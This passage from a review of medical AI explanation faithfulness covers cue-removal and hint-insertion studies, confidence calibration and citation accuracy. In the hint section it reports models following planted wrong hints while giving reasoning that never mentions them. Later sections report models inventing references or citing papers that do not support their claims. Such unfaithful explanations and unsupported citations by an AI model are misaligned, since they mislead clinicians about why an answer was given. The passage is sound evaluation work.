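The example shows only that redundancy could have produced the whole gap. Bolla and colleagues also found that scores rose with the difficulty of the question, which fits redundancy and shortcuts equally well. Afolabi and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the influence of the findings, because single removals cannot capture how findings work together, and Bolla and colleagues concede that redundant cues may remain in the text. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to remove all the cited findings together. If the answer stayed the same, it evidently did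 not depend on them, and a shortcut or a remembered exam question would become the more likely explanation.

### How often do answers change with nothing removed?

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so an answer can change when the same question is asked twice. Afolabi and colleagues do not report how often this happened, so we can't tell how many of the changes in their first experiment resulted from the removals.

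Bolla and colleagues did measure it but did not subtract it from their scores. They asked every question ten times and recorded the share of runs that gave the same answer. This puts a minimum on how often two runs disagree by chance. If a model gives its possible answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

chance that two runs agree = p₁² + p₂² + … ≤ the largest p

If the most common answer appears in 92% of runs, two runs will disagree at least 8% of the time. For a second comparison, Bolla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reword each question three times without changing its clinical content.

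| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Minimum disagreement between identical runs | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 8% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 17% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 8% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 9% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 4% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 27% | 51% |

For three of the six models, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept the model had cited. Chance could account for almost all of OpenBioLLM's score. But for DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma, removing a cited concept changed the answer much more often than rewording or repeating the question did, so at least some of the concepts they cited probably did matter. The removal runs may have used less randomness than the ten repeats, in which case the figures for chance should be lower. GPT-4o-mini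 may also have altered some questions while rewording them.

Chance may also contribute to the correctness paradox. A model's confidence tends to be lower on questions it gets wrong, so its answers to them will change more often whatever the researchers remove. This would also help explain why scores were lower on questions the model answered consistently, a pattern Bolla and colleagues interpret as a sign of stable shortcuts.

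They make a similar argument about agreement between models. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only about 9% of the concepts they cited. But a single model's answers to the same question also shared only 3% to 14% of their concepts from one run to the next. Much of the disagreement is therefore probably about wording, such as "cardiac anomalies" in one answer and "heart defect" in the next.

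### How do you remove what the question never states?

The newborn's case, as Bolla and colleagues print it, mentions neither DiGeorge syndrome nor underactive parathyroid glands. The model inferred both from the baby's features. Bolla and colleagues report that removing each concept changed the answer, but their method removes a concept's explicit mention from the question, and the printed case has no such mention of either.

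If they left the text unchanged, the model received the same question again and the change in its answer was due to chance. That is quite possible, since one of the three rewordings of this case also changed GPT-4o-mini's answer. If they deleted the features that suggest DiGeorge syndrome, they removed the baby's heart abnormality a second time and counted it under another name. They might also have deleted the option about parathyroid hormone, forcing the model to choose another answer. Each of these would make the score harder to interpret. Leaving out the two inferred concepts lowers the score from 3/5 to 1/3.

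An inference needs a different test. Following Lanham and colleagues, an engineer could edit the written reasoning to name another syndrome and let the model continue from there. With full access to the model, researchers can also suppress its internal representation of the diagnosis, as Anthropic did with pre-eclampsia. Someone who can only send questions to a commercial service can still tell the model to assume that a genetic test has ruled out DiGeorge syndrome. This adds information instead of removing it, but still shows whether the answer depends on the diagnosis.

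### Inserting a hint

Afolabi and colleagues' third experiment avoids the redundancy problem. They added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each question and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning with the answer. The hint was right in one version and wrong in the other. The table gives percentages of the 100 questions.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
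| Correct with no hint | 91 | 89 | 87 |
| Correct with a wrong hint | 26 | 20 | 13 |
| Chose the wrong option in the hint | 74 | 80 | 85 |
| Mentioned the wrong hint | 0 | 51 | 0 |

A wrong hint points to an answer that the rest of the case does not support, so if the model switches to that answer, the hint must have made the difference. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the models chose the hinted option on only two or three of the 100 questions before the hint was added and on 74 or more after. When the written reasoning is then based on the patient's symptoms and omits the hint, it leaves out the main cause of the answer.

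Claude followed wrong hints 80% of the time, whether or not it mentioned them. When the hints were right, none of the models mentioned them, even though the hints changed between 9 and 14 answers per model.

These figures may somewhat understate how open the models were. The researchers identified acknowledgements with a program that searched for phrases such as "the hint suggests", which could miss subtler ones. The models may also have reasoned at greater length before writing their short replies, and the experiment covered only the replies. A model could also reasonably believe the hint, since the user presented it as a fact. Afolabi and colleagues accept this but argue that a safe medical system has to weigh such a claim against the rest of the case.

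Hint tests can show that an explanation omitted a cause the researchers planted, but they can't show whether the model used the medical findings it named when no hint was present. A hint that states the answer also isn't much like the influences in ordinary practice, where a doctor is more likely to mention that a colleague suspects a stroke or paste in a note with an earlier diagnosis. Afolabi and colleagues used only explicit hints and recommend testing ambiguous and contradictory ones.

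In their second experiment, Afolabi and colleagues gave the models worked examples in which the correct answer was always in the same place, here option B, as Turpin and colleagues had done. The models wrongly chose B on only 1% or 2% of new questions, and none mentioned the position. Not mentioning it is no evidence of unfaithfulness, because the position had not influenced the answers. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that newer models resist this cue better, or that the questions were too easy for it to matter.

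Ji and colleagues (2025) tried seven kinds of hint in *MedOmni-45°*, a set of medical questions made for this purpose. They measured accuracy and two aspects of safety: how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and how often the model resisted a misleading one. According to Afolabi and colleagues, no model did well on all three measures.

A doctor can also influence a model's answer by questioning it. In *A Pilot Study on Doubt Robustness of LLMs in Clinical Prediction Explanation*, models explained predictions of whether hospital patients would die and indicated whether they agreed with those predictions. When the user expressed doubt, ordinary models often reversed their position. Reasoning models reversed less often. Asking "Are you sure?" is therefore a poor way to check an explanation, because a reversal may reflect the question's tone rather than weak evidence.

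### What physicians and laypeople made of the text

Afolabi and colleagues also had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the same models' replies to 30 health questions from an online forum, on a scale from 1 to 5. The physicians scored properties such as accuracy and potential harm. The laypeople, whose average age was about 25, scored trustworthiness, clarity and whether the replies offered clear steps to take.

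The physicians rated ChatGPT highest for medical accuracy (4.0, against 3.7 for Claude and 3.5 for Gemini) and by a wider margin for completeness (4.2, against 3.2 and 3.0). The laypeople found ChatGPT and Claude about equally trustworthy (4.0 and 3.9), but they found ChatGPT's replies the hardest to understand. The replies that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be less clear, so a patient might well prefer worse advice because it is easier to read.

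The physicians' scores measure only whether a reply is correct and coherent, though the paper describes them as an assessment of faithfulness. ChatGPT received the highest scores, yet it never mentioned a hint that changed about seven in ten of its answers. The two results come from different questions, but they suggest that physicians' approval is weak evidence that a model discloses its reasons.

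### Does stated confidence track accuracy?

A model can also write down how confident it is in its answer, which would address another question on the clinician's checklist. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 655 medical licensing exam questions and two rewordings of each, for a total of 1,965. Each model had to divide 100% confidence among four options. On average, the models gave their answers 76.1% confidence when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong.

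A confidence figure can fail in two ways. It can be too high or too low on average, as with Google's Gemini, which was right 59% of the time but gave an average confidence of 87%. A hospital could correct for that by reading 87% as 59%. More seriously, the figure can be nearly the same for right and wrong answers, and then no such correction would help a doctor decide which answers to doubt. GPT-4o had one of the widest gaps, averaging 64% when right and 59% when wrong, but its figures for individual answers typically varied by about 15 points either way, so a doctor would learn almost nothing from seeing "60%".

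The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. One alternative is to use the probabilities from the decision models that Freyer and colleagues tested. Another is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. In Bolla and colleagues' results, the model with the most consistent answers, MedGemma, was also the most accurate (87%), and the least consistent, OpenBioLLM, was the least accurate (55%). Consistency may therefore be a useful sign that an answer is right, but six models are too few to settle this, and a model can be consistently wrong. Consistency also doesn't show that the explanation is faithful.

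### A test procedure

An engineer who can only send questions to a model and read its replies can still avoid most of the problems in the two medical studies:

1. Ask the unchanged question about twenty times, each time in a new conversation. Record the answers and the findings that the reasoning cites.
2. Separate the findings stated in the question from the model's own inferences. Remove each stated finding everywhere it appears, including where the text repeats it in other words, and ask another twenty times.
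3. Remove the findings in pairs, then all together. For comparison, remove a passage of similar length that the reasoning did not cite.
4. Restore the text and insert a realistic hint that points to a different answer. Record how often the answer changes and how often the reasoning mentions the hint.
5. Compare every result with the first step, and treat only the difference as an effect.

For drug A, suppose the abstract reports the stroke rates and its conclusion repeats that the drug prevents strokes. An engineer might get these invented results:

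| Version of the question | "Yes" answers in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 |
| Without the stroke rates | 16 |
| Without the conclusion | 17 |
| Without the stroke rates or the conclusion | 5 |
| Without an uncited sentence about funding | 18 |
| With "a senior colleague advises against drug A" | 6 |

Removing either passage alone lowers the count by only one or two in twenty, which could easily be chance, so those tests by themselves would suggest that the model ignored the trial's main result. Removing both passages lowers the count by 13, which shows that the answer depended on the result and that either passage alone was enough. The colleague's opinion lowers it by 12. If the reasoning behind the new "no" answers discusses only bleeding and age, the doctor should not take it as a full account of why the model changed its answer.

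If the model had still answered yes 17 times without either passage, the engineer would next have asked the question without the abstract, to see whether the answer came from training.

The procedure is practical for a sample of questions but not for every answer. With five cited findings, there are 17 versions of the question (one unchanged, five with one finding removed, ten with two removed and one with all five removed), not counting hints or comparison passages. At 20 replies per version, that makes 340 replies. A hospital could run the procedure on a few dozen typical questions before adopting a system, and again after each update to the model. A doctor with one patient can try a small part of it by asking the question again in a new conversation, leaving out the finding that the reasoning relies on most. If the answer changes, the doctor should also repeat the original question, because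 the answer might have changed anyway.

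## Attaching sources to an answer

A doctor can open the paper that a system cites, which is quicker than asking the same question twenty times and doesn't take an engineer. How much the doctor learns from the paper depends partly on how the system produced the citation. The model can recall a reference from training or cite documents while it writes from them, or a separate step can search for sources after the answer is finished.

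### How citations come about

A closed-book model writes a reference the way it writes any other text, by predicting which words are likely to come next. References have a regular form, so a model can easily combine a real stroke researcher, a real journal and a suitable year into a reference to a paper that does not exist. The doctor discovers this by searching PubMed for the title and finding nothing. Masanneck and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, mention that in their earlier test on neurology guidelines, the only model that did not invent sources was one that searched the web.

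A system that retrieves documents first can copy the reference from the search result, so it should rarely invent one. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (2026), Lotan, Omar and colleagues examined all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence returned for 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated, though three abstracts had attribution errors. The more likely problem is that the paper does not support the sentence it is attached to. The model may misread the paper, as the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy researchers found in some of OpenEvidence's answers. It may also attach the reference to the wrong sentence, or add a claim from memory between two sourced ones. A reader can find these errors only by checking the source. Lotan and colleagues did not check whether the references supported the claims, and OpenEvidence returned about 33 references per answer, far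 more than a doctor will open.

When a separate step adds the sources afterwards, it typically searches for passages that resemble a finished sentence. The papers it finds exist and are at least on the right topic, but a passage can resemble a sentence without supporting it. A search for "Drug A prevents recurrent stroke in patients over 80" would probably find a trial of the drug even if it enrolled nobody over 80, though the doctor would notice the mismatch on reading the abstract. Searching for a sentence claiming that a drug works also tends to find papers that support the claim and miss those that contradict it, and this one-sided selection is harder to notice.

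### From question to linked answer

PubMed Reasoner, which searches PubMed before it answers, illustrates how many steps lie between a question and a linked answer. Zhang and colleagues built it roughly as follows, with drug A as the example:

1. **Query.** A language model proposes subject headings, gives a reason for each, and joins them with AND or OR. For drug A, they might be the drug's name, "stroke" and "aged, 80 and over".
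2. **Search.** PubMed returns a list of records. From the titles and abstracts, the model judges whether each heading captures a core concept, brings in relevant articles, and adds something the other headings don't. It then rewrites the query and searches again.
3. **Ranking.** PubMed sorts the results by relevance. The system considers only the top 20 and drops those that look irrelevant.
4. **Passage selection.** The model reads the remaining articles five at a time and keeps passages that directly address the question. After each batch it judges whether it has enough.
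5. **Writing.** The model condenses the passages into one paragraph, under instructions to add nothing and to leave each article's PubMed number in place. It then writes the answer and a rationale from that paragraph.
6. **Linking.** The PubMed numbers that survive into the rationale are the citations.

Most of the wrong answers that Zhang and colleagues analysed arose in the early steps. In 54.1% of them, the search found no articles, often because the model had added headings that were too specific. In another 29.3%, the query lacked an essential concept, and the rest were technical failures such as timeouts. An overly specific heading could easily make the query for drug A fail too, because "aged, 80 and over" might exclude the only trial.

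The system can still answer when its search fails, because the instructions for the final step allow the model to add its own knowledge if the sources are insufficient. In the version built on Gemini, 82.64% of answers cited at least one passage that had passed the system's own checks. Without the step that refines the query, only 64.46% did. For the 84-year-old patient, "no trial found in patients over 80" would be much more useful than a fluent "yes" from the model's memory.

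Zhang and colleagues also had a GPT-4 model compare PubMed Reasoner's explanations with those of Gemini without any search, using only questions that both had answered correctly. The GPT-4 model rated PubMed Reasoner higher on how well evidence supported the claims in 55.4% of the PubMedQA comparisons, and Gemini higher in 40.8%. But it was given only the question and the two answers, not the cited articles, so the result may largely reflect the presence of PubMed numbers. No clinicians rated the explanations.

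### Checking an answer one claim at a time

Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, describe a system that retrieves sources both before and after writing an answer. It first answers from the seven guideline passages that best match the question. It then splits the answer into "atomic facts", the smallest statements that can stand alone. A typical answer contained seven. For each fact, the system retrieves seven new passages and labels the fact true or false. It rewrites any fact labelled false and checks it again, up to three times, then rewrites the whole answer to include the corrections. GPT-4o carried out every step in the main experiments.

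Suppose the first answer was "Drug A prevents recurrent stroke in patients over 80 but doubles major bleeding." The system would check the stroke and bleeding claims separately. If the guidelines covered the trial, it should accept the bleeding claim and limit the stroke claim to younger patients. It also treats the question as a source, so that it doesn't mark "the patient is 84" as false because no guideline mentions this patient.

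Medical experts assessed the results on four sets of questions:

| | Prostate cancer (used to tune the system) | Prostate and breast cancer | Real tumour board cases | Neurology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| Incorrect facts that the system caught | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
| "False" labels that were right | 66% | 100% | 85% | 86% |
| Hallucinations caught | 50% | 38% | 25% | 0% |
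| Answers improved | 20% | 10% | 50% | 7.7% |
| Answers made worse | 8% | 0% | 7.5% | 3% |

On the three sets not used for tuning, the system missed about half of the incorrect facts. The hallucination detection rate of up to 80% in the paper's abstract is for a different model, MedGemma 27B, on the tuning set. Hallucinations made up at most 2% of the facts in any of the four sets, so the detection rates are based on a handful of cases and could easily have been quite different.

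The improvement in half of the tumour board cases is the most encouraging result, because these were real patients whose treatment a team of specialists had to decide. However, one medically trained scientist rated that set under supervision, whereas four blinded physicians rated the prostate and breast cancer set.

It is less clear that checking each claim against guidelines improves answers more than a simpler method would. Vladika and colleagues compared this fact-checking with "self-refine", in which the model criticizes its own answer and rewrites it. On an automatically graded test of adherence to guidelines, fact-checking raised GPT-4o's score from 25.4 to 26.5, and self-refine raised it to 28.3. With the more recent Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two methods did about equally well. Fact-checking was clearly better for a very small model, Llama 3.2 3B, raising its score from 20.2 to 24.6, while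 self-refine raised it to 21.0. For a strong model, the main benefit of fact-checking is probably that the doctor gets a source for each claim, but it takes about ten times the computation of the initial answer.

Links from facts to their source passages are sometimes wrong. The best method of tracing a fact to its passage ranked the right passage first 75% of the time, so a doctor who opens only the first link would land on the wrong passage for one fact in four. The right passage was among the top three 91.9% of the time.

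This kind of check also can't detect what an answer omits. An answer that gives only the stroke rates for drug A will pass because every atomic fact in it is true, even though it leaves out the bleeding and the age limit.

### The source cited and the source used

Post-rationalization, where the cited paper supports a claim but the model did not rely on it, affected up to 57% of citations in Wallat and colleagues' experiment and about one in seven in Khan and Bhuyan's. Abbas and colleagues' test with false dates probably underestimates the use of memory, because it counts only cases in which the model followed its memory over a passage that contradicted it. When the passage and the memory agree, as they usually do, the test cannot show which one the model used.

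All three tests used general questions, but there is some indirect evidence from medicine. Zhang and colleagues print nine questions about childhood obesity that GPT-4o answered both alone and as part of PubMed Reasoner. Eight of the answers were "yes" both times, so they don't show whether the articles had any effect. The ninth question was whether less screen time improves the body mass index of obese children. GPT-4o alone answered yes. As part of PubMed Reasoner, it answered no, citing a meta-analysis of 14 trials in which children spent less time at screens but their body mass index did not improve significantly. The article very probably changed this answer.

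The articles can also change the explanation even when the verdict stays the same. When asked whether breastfeeding lowers the risk of obesity, GPT-4o without the search answered yes and wrote that multiple studies had demonstrated a reduction. With the search, it still answered yes but called the evidence mixed and cited a study that found no association.

Masanneck and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they changed only where each model could search. They asked three models from the search company Perplexity 130 questions based on American Academy of Neurology guidelines, four times each, first letting them search the whole web and then only the academy's website and journals. Blinded neurologists rated the answers.

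| Model | Correct, open web | Correct, academy sources only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% |

Restricting the search would have made little difference if the models had mostly answered from memory. The gains of 8 to 18 points are probably close to the maximum, since the restricted search covered exactly the sites that held the answers. The experiment also can't show whether any particular citation was faithful.

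Whether a system finds its sources before or after it answers matters little to a doctor who only wants to check a claim against the cited abstract. It matters more to one who treats the citation as a sign that the system has weighed the evidence. Suppose only one of five trials of drug A found a benefit. If a model answers "yes" from its training and then attaches the favourable trial, the answer will always pass the doctor's check. A system that reads all five trials before it writes could at least report the disagreement.

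The difference also matters to whoever maintains the system. A hospital that replaces an outdated guideline in the document collection expects the answers to change, but an answer the model generated from memory may stay the same and only gain a new link. Answers from Vladika and colleagues' system mix both kinds of statement. The system used the guidelines to rewrite facts that its check found false, but for facts the check found true, the link shows only that a guideline supports them.

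### Do tools that cite give better answers?

Two comparisons from June 2026 reached opposite conclusions. The first, by Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*, came from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin. It tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which belongs to a widely used clinical reference, against three general models. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports the scores on 500 MedQA questions and on 500 items from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released:

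| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

The researchers also used 100 questions that NYU physicians had asked the hospital's internal version of GPT. Three physicians from a blinded group of twelve rated each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety. The general models again scored highest, and the two clinical tools scored about the same as Google's AI search summaries.

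OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) and *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) describe the objections. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general models may have seen the answers in training. AI models graded HealthBench, and UpToDate's owner argued that such graders favour answers from similar models. OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, because the NYU group was building its own clinical model and had asked OpenEvidence for programming access, which the company refused. The senior author, Eric Oermann, replied that the group had disclosed its relevant interests and stood by the results.

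The 100 physician questions were not public, so the objection about training data, though reasonable, doesn't apply to them. Two outside experts whom Spichak interviewed found that part the most convincing. Its weakness is that nobody outside the group can inspect the full set of questions or check how the researchers chose them. One of the experts, Marzyeh Ghassemi, also thought that raters might favour general models for their fluency.

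According to Palmer, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers three days after the NYU paper appeared. The result was *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). It used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence in a single week, lightly reworded to protect privacy. In 1,156 comparisons, 149 physicians saw two answers side by side, without the systems' names, to a question from their own specialty. They judged which was better on five measures. The score is a win difference:

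win difference = (comparisons won − comparisons lost) / all comparisons

Physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, less accurate in 14.7%, and equally accurate in the other 40%. OpenEvidence's win difference (wins minus losses) for accuracy was about 30 points against GPT-5.5 and 24.7 points against all three general models together. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had win differences close to zero, and GPT-5.5's was −21.1 points, perhaps partly because its answers were usually shorter than those they were compared with.

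None of the researchers works for OpenEvidence. They set the statistical analysis in advance, ran it without knowing which system was which, and released the data. But the company supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. Physicians who already had an OpenEvidence account favoured it on accuracy by 33.8 points, compared with 22.6 points among those who did not, so familiarity may explain part of the lead but not all.

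Where the questions came from probably explains some of the conflict between the two studies. The general models won on questions that doctors had asked a general model, and OpenEvidence won on those asked of OpenEvidence. Oermann told Palmer that NYU physicians tended to send GPT short questions, while the questions in the other study were much longer. Feng and colleagues also had AI models grade the same answers, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own, which partly supports UpToDate's complaint about automatic grading.

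In a third comparison, NOHARM, the research network ARISE looked for dangerous errors in answers to questions drawn from real requests to specialists. Palmer reports severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases for four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, and in 8.9% to 24.6% for general models. The most common severe error was leaving out a critical recommendation. This is probably better evidence for the clinical tools than the study of OpenEvidence's own questions, because the company did not supply the test. All these results are also becoming outdated. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that OpenEvidence released three new models in September and that its Darwin model scored 100% on MedQA.

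Neither of the June studies isolates the effect of citations. The tools differ from the general models in many other ways, such as the underlying model, the documents they search, and the length and layout of their answers. In Feng and colleagues' study, the general models could also search the web, so the study did not compare a system with sources to systems without them.

In that study, about two thirds of the physicians saw only the text, and the rest saw the text with its references.

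| OpenEvidence's win difference | Text only | Text with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | 35.7 |
| Clinical utility | 29.6 | 46.2 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | 59.3 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 51.6 |
| Ease of verification | 26.2 | 59.7 |

Answers understandably look easier to verify when the references are visible. The increases for accuracy and completeness are more surprising, because showing the references did not change the text of the answers. The increase for accuracy could be chance, since different physicians rated the two versions and the margins of error overlap. The physicians may also have recognised OpenEvidence's answers from the references, or taken a list of good journals as a sign that the answer was right. They probably did not check many of the papers, because the median time to read two answers and make all five judgements was 127 seconds.

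To measure how citing sources affects a model's answers, researchers would have to give the model the same passages twice, ask it for citations only one of those times, and have physicians grade both answers with the references hidden.

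## Checking that a cited source supports the claim

The physicians who compared OpenEvidence with general models probably seldom opened the cited papers. A doctor who does open one has three questions to answer, which Peng and Feng (2026) set out in *When fluency outpaces provenance*: does the source exist, does it support the specific claim, and is it adequate for the reader's situation and intended action? Searching PubMed for the title answers the first. The second requires comparing the claim with the source's text, and the third requires knowing details of the study, such as its design, date and patients.

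Suppose the system writes that "in a trial, fewer patients had a recurrent stroke on drug A than on placebo" and links to the trial's abstract. The abstract supports this sentence but is still inadequate for a decision about an 84-year-old, because the trial enrolled nobody over 80. It does not support the stronger claim in the original example, "Drug A prevents recurrent stroke in patients over 80". A developer could therefore raise a system's support score just by making it write more cautious sentences, and the doctor would still have to notice the age limit unaided.

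Doctors sometimes don't check whether a cited source supports the claim. Super and colleagues interviewed one who looks at which sources an answer uses. That helps the doctor judge whether the sources are reputable, but not whether they contain the claim.

### Does the source exist?

Models that answer from memory still invent references. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) switched off search in GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 and asked each for ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of brain conditions. Of the 300 references, 85 (28.3%) did not exist, and another 80 had an error such as a wrong author or page. DeepSeek invented 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok 50%. The instructions probably increased the number of invented references. Seifi and Seyfi told the models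 not to fabricate anything but also required exactly ten references, all from 2020 or later, so a model that could recall fewer than ten had to break one of these instructions.

Systems that search have nearly eliminated this problem, as Lotan and colleagues found for OpenEvidence. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gave unsolved research questions to AI agents that could query PubMed and other databases, and only 0.7% of the agents' 4,863 citations did not lead to a source.

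However, a working link is weaker evidence than it looks. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Med-V1*. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions without search, under seven instructions about how to cite. They then tried to match each reference to a PubMed record and checked whether the matched paper supported the claim.

| Citation format requested | References matched to PubMed | Claims the matched paper did not support |
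|---|---|---|
| NLM, AMA or Vancouver style | 61.4% to 83.3% | 42.8% to 55.8% (all five styles together) |
| APA or MLA style | 44.6% to 50.4% | 42.8% to 55.8% (all five styles together) |
| PubMed number only | 100% | GPT-4o 96.3%, GPT-5 85.7% |
| DOI (a permanent article identifier) only | Fewer than half | GPT-4o over 80%, GPT-5 47.5% |

Of the citation formats, PubMed IDs always matched a real paper but supported the claim least often. PubMed numbers its records in sequence, so almost any ID a model makes up belongs to some paper. GPT-5, for example, cited the ID of an article on imaging in keyhole surgery for a claim about skin moisturisers. A program that checks only whether the ID exists would accept that citation, so it should also compare the record's title and authors with any the model gave.

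A failed match doesn't prove a reference is invented, either. PubMed leaves out many books, websites and national guidelines, and a wrong page number can make a matching program miss a real reference. Jin and colleagues count every failure as a fabrication, which probably overstates the problem somewhat. Seifi and Seyfi's raters took the safer approach of also searching Google Scholar and two other services before calling a reference fabricated.

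A doctor also should not rely on finding the reference in another paper's bibliography. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) reports an audit in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fake references in 2,810 published biomedical papers. Only about one in 24,000 of the references screened was fake, but the rate has grown more than twelvefold since 2023.

### Does the source support the claim?

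In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a program called SourceCheckup to test on a large scale whether sources support the statements that cite them. They asked seven models 800 common medical questions and checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by their sources. Web search helped, but about 30% of the statements by GPT-4o with search were still unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

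Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes an earlier round of the study, with five models and 1,200 questions. In one answer, GPT-4 with search recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction. The source discussed only biphasic devices, which send it both ways and use less energy. A doctor who saw that the source was real and about defibrillators would have had little reason to suspect the number. Only 30% of answers were fully supported when the questions came from a Reddit forum where the public asks doctors for advice. Answers to questions based on reference texts were better supported.

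The scoring was lenient in that a statement passed if any source in the same answer supported it. A doctor who opened only the link beside the statement might have found less support.

GPT-4 did the checking in that round, and it agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. According to Stanford HAI, this was more than the doctors agreed with one another. But a checker with a 12% error rate can still distort the totals. Suppose it wrongly rejects 12% of supported statements and wrongly accepts 12% of unsupported ones. If 24% of statements are really unsupported, it will report about 30%:

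0.24 × 0.88 + 0.76 × 0.12 ≈ 0.30

The true error rates may be less symmetrical than this, so the calculation shows only how far such a figure could be off.

Jin and colleagues found worse results for answers from memory. Even when a reference in a standard style matched a PubMed record, the paper failed to support roughly half of the claims. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o on this measure, though it made far more claims. In the Vancouver style, it made about 36 claims per answer, and matched papers supported about 8 of them. Human experts who answered the same questions made about 10 claims each.

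Newer models have replaced all the models tested in these two audits, so the figures are weak evidence about a product that a hospital might buy today. Jeong's June 2026 audit is more relevant. Of the citations that led to a real paper, 15.9% led to one that did not support the claim. In one example, an agent correctly reported that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91% effective and named the right trial, but gave the PubMed number of an eye study. A doctor could find the right paper by searching for the trial's name, but that would not help in the defibrillator example.

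Jeong's figures for support are limited because they cover three open-weight models rather than the leading commercial ones, and because a language model judged every citation. The rate of apparent errors fell by a third, from 15.9% to 10.6%, when Jeong used a judge from a different family of models.

### How often do human authors get it wrong?

Jin and colleagues also ran their checker on clinical practice guidelines, which expert committees write and doctors rely on heavily. They collected 6,152 guideline articles published between 2015 and 2025 and extracted about 57,000 statements that each cited a single source. The checker flagged 5% of the statements as contradicted by their source. Two annotators reviewed 100 of these and confirmed 32.

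If that share holds for all the flags, about 1.6% of the citations contradict their source. The estimate is rough because the sample contained equal numbers of strong and partial contradictions, unlike the full set. Seventeen of the 32 confirmed errors concerned whether a treatment works. One guideline stated that exercise before a knee replacement improved patients' physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the pilot study it cited had found no lasting benefit over those 12 weeks.

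The 43% to 56% for GPT-4o and GPT-5 counts every claim that the cited paper did not at least partly support, including those on which the paper was silent, so it can't be compared directly with this 1.6%. By the same standard, 45.8% of the experts' citations in the guidelines would fail, because the checker found at least partial support for 54.2%.

The checker probably misses much of the support that exists, since guideline committees are unlikely to misattribute nearly half of their citations. If so, the models' figures are inflated too. The comparison is imperfect because guideline statements differ in kind from answers to patients' questions, but it suggests that the experts and these two models differed most clearly in whether their references existed.

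### How automatic checkers work and fail

Like Vladika and colleagues' system, most checkers split an answer into single claims, but they then fetch the source cited for each claim instead of searching for new passages. A language model classifies the source as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The final score is the share of claims that are supported, or the share of answers in which every claim is supported.

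Jin and colleagues trained a small model, Med-V1, to judge whether a source supports a claim. It rates each claim and source pair from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong agreement) and writes a short explanation. To create the training data, GPT-4o-mini generated two claims about each of a million PubMed articles, one that the article would support and one that it would refute. A search tool then found other articles relevant to each claim, and three language models voted on the rating. On five sets of test questions, the two versions of Med-V1 matched the existing labels about 73% of the time. They performed about as well as GPT-5 and are much cheaper to run.

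Med-V1 reads only titles and abstracts, which is probably the main reason it found so little support for the guidelines' claims. If a guideline states that drug A caused more bleeding in patients with kidney disease, but that result appears only in a table in the full paper, the checker will rate the abstract as neutral. This limitation caused some of the 68 flags that the annotators did not confirm. It is hard to avoid because hospitals and developers may not have access to the full text of every paper.

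Another difficulty is that a source may cover only part of a claim. One test claim stated that four treatments, including prolonged exposure therapy and stress management, reduce the symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. The source covered only two of them. The test's label was "not enough information", but Med-V1's was "partial agreement", which Jin and colleagues consider defensible. However, they count partial agreement as support in their audit, so the claim would pass, and a doctor considering prolonged exposure therapy would find nothing about it in the source. Splitting the claim into four, one for each treatment, would solve this particular problem.

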